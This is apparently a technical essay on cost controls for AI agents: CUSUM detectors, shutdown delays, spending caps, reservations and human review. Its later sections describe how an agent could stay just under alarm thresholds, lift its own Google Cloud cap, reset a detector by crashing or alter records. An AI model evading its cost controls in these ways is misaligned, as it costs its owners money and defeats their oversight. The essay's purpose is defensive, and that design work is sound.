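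The detectors should receive readings both per call and per hour, because the choice of unit affects each type of detector differently. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) points out that a CUSUM subtracts its allowance once per reading, so irregular gaps between an agent's actions do not affect it. A moving average whose weights decay at a fixed rate per minute, however, behaves differently for fast and slow agents.

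The comparison would test three simple rules (a limit on single readings, a fixed multiple of average spending, and Zhang and colleagues' growth monitor) against a moving average and two CUSUMs, one on dollars and one on their logarithms. Each method needs a threshold chosen by trial on the clean logs, because textbook thresholds assume normally distributed data. *Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents* (2026) gives an example of this procedure. In that study, an agent answers six differently worded questions about one image, and CUSUMs add up the inconsistencies. The researchers simulated clean conditions, recorded the highest value any CUSUM reached in each simulation, and set a common threshold of 14.54, which only 5 per cent of those maxima exceeded.

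Matching the detectors' false-alarm rates takes a lot of clean data. To measure an average of 1,000 readings between false alarms to within about 10 per cent, researchers would need to observe around 100 false alarms, which takes about 100,000 clean readings. That is 2,500 runs of 40 calls each, or the hourly costs of 100 agents over six weeks.

They would then insert runaways at random moments, using the same moments for every detector. AWS lists three patterns that owners of agents should expect: spikes in token use from reasoning loops, storms of tool calls, and growing memory. The experiment could reproduce them with three kinds of change:

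- jumps, made by repeating a failed call or multiplying costs by 1.25, 2, 10 or 100;
- growth, made by adding tokens to the history at each step and repricing every later call;
- drift, made by adding a constant excess of between a tenth and half a standard deviation.

Khan's catalogue could supply realistic faults. Testers should introduce some of them during live runs by actually breaking a tool, because they can't tell from edited logs how an agent would have reacted.

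The score should be the undetected excess in dollars. If a detector misses a runaway, all the excess up to the end of the log would count, which prevents the distortion in the hallucination delays. The excess must also include the reading that sets off the alarm. When Khan tested a budget control that checks costs after each call, the average overshoot equalled the cost of the call that crossed the limit. An alarm before the inserted change would count only as a false alarm, and the detector would then reset and continue.

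The researchers should publish the worst 5 per cent of losses as well as the mean, since a few long delays can account for most of the total loss when spending doubles. If the standard deviation of the losses is about equal to their mean, roughly 400 insertions of each type and size would usually be enough to detect a 20 per cent difference in mean loss between two detectors.

The formulas already predict part of the outcome. The table gives mean detection delays, measured in readings, when both detectors average about 938 readings between false alarms.

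| Costs and change | CUSUM (k = 0.5) | Limit on single readings |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean rises by one standard deviation | 10 | 52 |
| The same, but each reading occurs twice in a row | 18 | 62 |
| Exponential, mean doubles | 15 | 31 |
| Exponential, mean rises tenfold | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects a rise of one standard deviation five times as fast as the limit when costs are normally distributed, but only twice as fast when they are exponential. With exponential costs, it detects a tenfold jump no faster than the limit. If an agent's hourly costs were exponential with a mean of $4, a doubling would waste about $60 before the CUSUM raised the alarm and about $122 before the limit did. A tenfold jump would waste over $70 with either method.

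## What an alarm should trigger: caps, throttling and human review

An alarm limits resource use only once a person or program acts on it. The agent keeps using resources while the alarm waits to be read, while its owner decides whether to believe it, and while the shutdown takes effect. A program can respond faster than a person, but then a false alarm interrupts useful work before anyone has checked it. The owner can also set a hard cap, which stops further use at a fixed total without statistical judgement, and may then question whether a detector is still useful.

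### Where the time goes

The total response time is the sum of the metering, detection, decision and shutdown delays. The table adds them up for the accounting agent, which spent about $833 a minute, and for the $4 agent when it overspends by a steady 15 cents an hour. The accounting agent's owner receives token counts every minute, five minutes late, while the $4 agent's owner receives hourly costs a day late. Both owners use a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The decision times are assumed to be 15 minutes for an engineer woken by the alarm and 12 hours for one who reads it the next morning.

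| Stage | Fast loop | Loss | Slow drift | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | 5.5 minutes | $4,600 | 24 hours | $3.60 |
| Detection | None after the first reading | $0 | 284 hours | $43 |
| Decision | 15 minutes | $12,500 | 12 hours | $1.80 |
| Shutdown | 16 minutes | $13,300 | 16 minutes | $0.04 |
| Total | 36.5 minutes | $30,400 | 320 hours | $48 |

The shutdown time comes from a test of Google's API keys. In each of ten trials, Aikido Security deleted a key and kept sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. According to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*, the median time from deletion to the last successful request was about 16 minutes. Some requests may fail before then, so $13,300 is closer to an upper limit. PPC Land mentions a developer whose charges rose by $200 in the 20 minutes after they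 deleted every key, though some of that may have been late billing for earlier calls.

In the fast loop, 85 per cent of the loss comes after the alarm, and a better detector would save nothing. In the slow drift, the delay in detection accounts for about 90 per cent of the loss, and an instant shutdown would save four cents. Owners should therefore automate the response if they are worried about loops, and improve the baseline and the detector if they are worried about drift.

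A harness that meters each call and can refuse to send the next one removes nearly all the delay in the fast loop, but it cannot stop machines that the agent has already rented. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes automatic responses that withdraw permissions or act on specific machines. Withdrawing permission to rent more would have left the DN42 agent's five machines running. Both kinds of response also depend on budget data, which AWS says are typically updated every 8 to 12 hours. At $4.50 a minute, the DN42 agent would spend $3,240 in 12 hours.

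### Four responses to an alarm

Suppose the $4 agent is eight hours into a ten-hour job when a false alarm goes off.

| Response | Effect on a real runaway | Harm of the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | None until someone acts | A few minutes of someone's attention |
| Throttle to half speed for an hour | Halves the spending rate | The job finishes half an hour late |
| Pause and ask | Stops it until someone answers | The job may wait until morning |
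| Stop | Ends it | Up to $32 and eight hours of work to repeat |

Stopping does less damage if the agent can leave usable notes. Without them, a job that needs more than one run may never finish, because each new run starts from the beginning. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reserves part of a run's time limit for writing these notes. With a limit of 60 minutes and a reserve of five, the agent works for 55 minutes and then has five to write down what it has done and what remains. The paper allows no time for notes when the owner uses the emergency switch.

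A stop can also leave an action half finished. An agent that has paid a supplier but not yet recorded the payment may pay again after a restart, so the safest time to pause is before a payment starts. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions among the irreversible actions that most need monitoring, and recommends controls before an action as well as during it.

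AWS's *Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* uses throttling for sustained high use and cutoffs for individual runaway sessions. *SPOQ* (2026) describes a system for teams of programming agents. In its first case study, one runaway agent used about $15 of tokens before anyone noticed. The paper recommends a warning at 80 per cent of a budget, throttling at 90 and a halt at 100. These levels depend only on how much of the budget is left, so a normal job that is nearly finished will also trigger the warning.

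The CUSUM instead lets the response depend on the strength of the evidence. The owner of the $4 agent could ask for a notification when the sum reaches 5, a pause at 7.35 and a stop at 10. False alarms at these levels are about 39 days, 14 months and 16 years apart. An overspend of $1 an hour would reach them after about 10, 15 and 20 hours, which gives a person time to step in before the pause or the stop. The accounting agent would cross all three levels on its first reading. For this to work, the sum has to keep running after the notification and return to zero only when someone has dealt with the cause.

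Throttling can hide a runaway from the detector. If a fault doubles the agent's spending to $8 an hour and the harness halves the agent's speed, the readings return to $4 and the sum starts to fall. While the throttle is on, the program should monitor the cost of each completed task or hold the sum where it is.

The person who receives the alarm needs to know what to do with it. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* warns against responding to every alert the same way, and recommends separate instructions for each common kind of runaway.

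### When a review pays for itself

Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, so checking a payment of 0.7 cents, the median in their data, costs 143 times what it could save, even if the payment is pure waste. By their calculation, running their detectors on the test traffic costs $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect payments worth $18. At 10 cents a review, the total cost would still be 1.3 times the value of the payments. With $1 reviews and the same error rates, the system would break even at a median payment of about 5 cents, and individual reviews are affordable for payments of a few dollars.

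They conclude that, for very small payments, a person should examine the agent once enough evidence has accumulated against it. How much evidence is enough remains an open question in their article, but a simple rule gives a rough answer. A review usually cannot recover money already spent, so its value lies in the waste it prevents. It pays if

p × r × D > C

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, r the excess per hour, D the number of hours the runaway would otherwise continue, and C the cost of the review.

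Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of 0.7 cents an hour, and a fault makes half of them unnecessary. Each payment is too small to justify even a $1 review, but the waste adds up to $3.50 an hour, or $588 if nobody notices for a week. A $1 review is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 0.17 per cent, and a $20 review if it is above 3.4 per cent.

The same rule applies to slow overspending. With a threshold of 7.35 and a runaway every 1,000 hours, about ten in eleven of the $4 agent's alarms are real. A $20 review then pays for itself if an overspend of $1 an hour would otherwise last another 22 hours, or if an overspend of 15 cents an hour would last another six days.

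### Reserving money before each call

A program that adds up the bill after each reply detects an overrun only after the call that caused it has finished. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that such a check also lets spending continue while the agent's tools run. The total must also include failed attempts, because providers may charge for them.

Khan tested five existing controls on an agent in a retry loop, with a spending cap of 2 cents. Three counted steps or turns instead of money, and two tracked money but checked it only after each call. All five overspent in all 30 of their runs. In a related test with other models, step limits let spending exceed the cap by as much as 1,395 per cent.

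Reserving the money first avoids this. Before each call, the program uses the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the reply to estimate the most the call could cost. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the program refuses the call. Otherwise it deducts the estimate, makes the call and refunds any unspent amount. Khan's version never overspent in the retry-loop test.

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, distinguishes reserving money for a call from checking that the call would fit within the budget. The check sets nothing aside, so another call can use the same money. The paper's system charges the full reservation if a call's outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement.

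Khan demonstrated the problem with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 0.060 cents. Each call cost 0.023 cents, so the budget covered only two calls. With an unprotected counter, all three checked the budget before any had recorded a cost, and all three went ahead. They overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock that let only one sub-agent at a time check the counter and reserve its estimated cost, they did not overspend in any of 30 runs.

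Khan's own program, written in Rust, also had no overspend in 30 runs. It treats a budget as an object that code can split or spend but not copy, and the compiler rejects any program that breaks this rule. The locked counter did just as well, as did a four-line Python counter in tests with a single agent. The advantage of the Rust version is that a programmer cannot forget the lock.

However, the program got its perfect score at 0.060 cents by refusing all three calls. It had given each sub-agent 0.020 cents, less than the 0.031 cents it had estimated for a call. With a budget of 0.100 cents, all three calls went through. Khan had also set the models' randomness to zero, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and show how the mechanism works more than how often it succeeds. In a separate test, 160 runs with varying randomness produced no overspend and no wrongful refusals.

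Safe estimates have to be high, and Khan's default reserves four to six times the actual cost. The program refunds the surplus after each call, so the excess matters mainly near the end of a budget or when many calls run at once. At five times the actual cost, ten parallel calls that cost 10 cents each need $5 of free budget instead of $1. In a test with 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents, the program completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and left almost a fifth of the money unspent. An adaptive estimator lowers the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count tokens brings it close to the actual cost, but adds one to two seconds to each call.

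Khan says the guarantee fails for reasoning models because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on the reply does not cover. It also fails if prices change or the provider misreports usage. Khan therefore recommends using the provider's own cap as an outer limit, but that cap may take effect late. Stephen and Babar note that Google's cap for Gemini has a delay of roughly ten minutes, and users pay for anything they spend during it. At the accounting agent's rate, that would be $8,300. Google Cloud suggests setting a cap slightly below the true limit, but a fast loop would need a much larger margin.

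### Limits the owner can read in advance

Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the worst case before a run begins. Their system divides a job into steps, each with a maximum number of attempts m. If a later step fails, it can reopen an earlier one, and everything that depends on it, for up to R repair rounds. The whole run then makes at most

(R + 1) × (sum of m over all steps)

attempts. A job with five steps, three attempts at each and two repair rounds can make at most 3 × 15 = 45. If a reservation limits each attempt to 50 cents, the job can cost at most $22.50. The limit on repair rounds has to cover the whole run, because two steps with separate limits could keep reopening each other's work.

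The system also stops after a set number of consecutive attempts that change nothing. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests on stalled runs, this rule saved between three and seven attempts with a cap of ten attempts and a window of three. The tests used a scripted worker, so they confirm the arithmetic but do not measure how often real agents stall.

A written limit does nothing unless a program enforces it. In one of the researchers' own runs, a job with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300 because the program checked the time only between attempts. After fixing this, they found that 65 of their 69 standard jobs allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, although real agents took a median of 48 seconds for one. They replaced these limits with 90 seconds per attempt, based on the 75th percentile of measured times. They argue that a limit based on the slowest attempt could never take effect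 before the cap on attempts.

### Why not rely on caps alone?

Unlike a detector, a cap needs no baseline or assumptions about how costs vary. It can also stop spending before the money is gone, and knowing the cap does not help an agent exceed it. An owner who can afford to lose the whole budget might reasonably use only a cap.

A cap has to leave room for the legitimate tasks that use the most resources. *SPOQ* recommends 50,000 input tokens for a standard task. An agent whose prompt starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each call would exceed that on its sixth call, if tokens count again each time the agent rereads them. Raising the cap lets the agent finish, but also allows more waste on shorter tasks.

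Smékal's repeated runs can be used to compare a per-run cap with a CUSUM on the logarithms of the costs. A cap that interrupts only one normal run in 1,000 would be about 2.5 times the median cost. If a fault then made every run 50 per cent more expensive, only about one run in 23 would reach the cap. The CUSUM, with a false alarm about every 938 runs, would detect the fault after six runs on average. The cap would also leave the fault in place, since most affected runs would finish normally.

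A cap that resets can also let a runaway resume if nobody has fixed it. Google Cloud, for example, sets the estimated spending back to zero and unblocks the service at the start of each month.

A detector cannot guarantee a maximum loss. Its expected delay is an average, so an individual alarm can take longer, and it cannot prevent the agent from spending money before the next reading arrives.

### A cap and a detector together

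Suppose the owner of the $4-an-hour agent, whose hourly standard deviation is $1, sets a cap of $12 an hour and enforces it with reservations. The owner also runs a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 7.35 that pauses the agent automatically. The table gives the most the agent could spend above its normal $2,880 in a 30-day month, even if it had complete control over its own costs.

| Controls | Maximum excess in a month |
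|---|---|
| Hourly cap only | $5,760 |
| CUSUM only | No limit |
| Both | $375 |

With only the cap, the agent can overspend by $8 in each of 720 hours. With only the CUSUM, the agent avoids an alarm over the first 719 hours if its total excess stays below about $367 (7.35 + 0.5 × 719), but it can then spend any amount in the last hour. With both, the last hour adds at most $8 to the excess.

With these two settings, an agent that jumps from normal spending to the cap triggers the pause at the end of that hour, because its standardised reading of 8 adds 7.5 to the sum. A loop like the accounting agent's would use up the hour's $12 in about a second and cost the owner $8 more than normal.

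The harness can prevent a slow shutdown from adding to the loss by releasing each hour's allowance only after the detector has processed the previous reading. If the detector raises an alarm, the harness withholds the next allowance, and the agent stops when its money runs out, without anyone having to delete a key. If the alarm only notified someone who took 12 hours to respond, the loss could grow by another $96.

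These figures depend on how steady the agent's spending is. An agent with the same mean but a standard deviation of $4 would have an equivalent cap of about $36 an hour and a maximum monthly excess of about $1,500. Adding a monthly cap of $3,000 would limit the earlier, steadier agent's excess to $120. But if that agent's spending in successive hours had a correlation of 0.7, the monthly cap would interrupt about one normal month in 33.

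### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

The calculation assumes that the agent cannot alter the meter, the detector or the cap. AWS recommends placing cost controls outside the agent's control loop, at the gateway that handles its requests, so that manipulated prompts cannot bypass them. The gateway should also hold the API key, so that the agent cannot call the API directly.

The agent also needs an account that cannot change its own limits. When a Google Cloud spending cap takes effect, Google emails the project's owners instructions for lifting it. An agent using an owner's login could read the email and lift the cap.

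Records need the same protection. Bhardwaj and colleagues store theirs outside the agent's workspace, and each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a later check will reveal an altered entry. No later entry holds the last one's fingerprint, so it has to be copied somewhere the agent cannot write. Their system also counts repair rounds from this record instead of keeping the number in memory, where a restart would erase it. A CUSUM's running total needs to be stored the same way, or an agent could reset it by crashing.

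Finally, the owner should test the stop switch before relying on it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests connecting the agent to a scripted provider that charges pretend prices, setting a cap, and checking that the run stops at or just after the limit and reports why it stopped. The test can also include a false alarm, to see whether the agent can resume its work afterwards.
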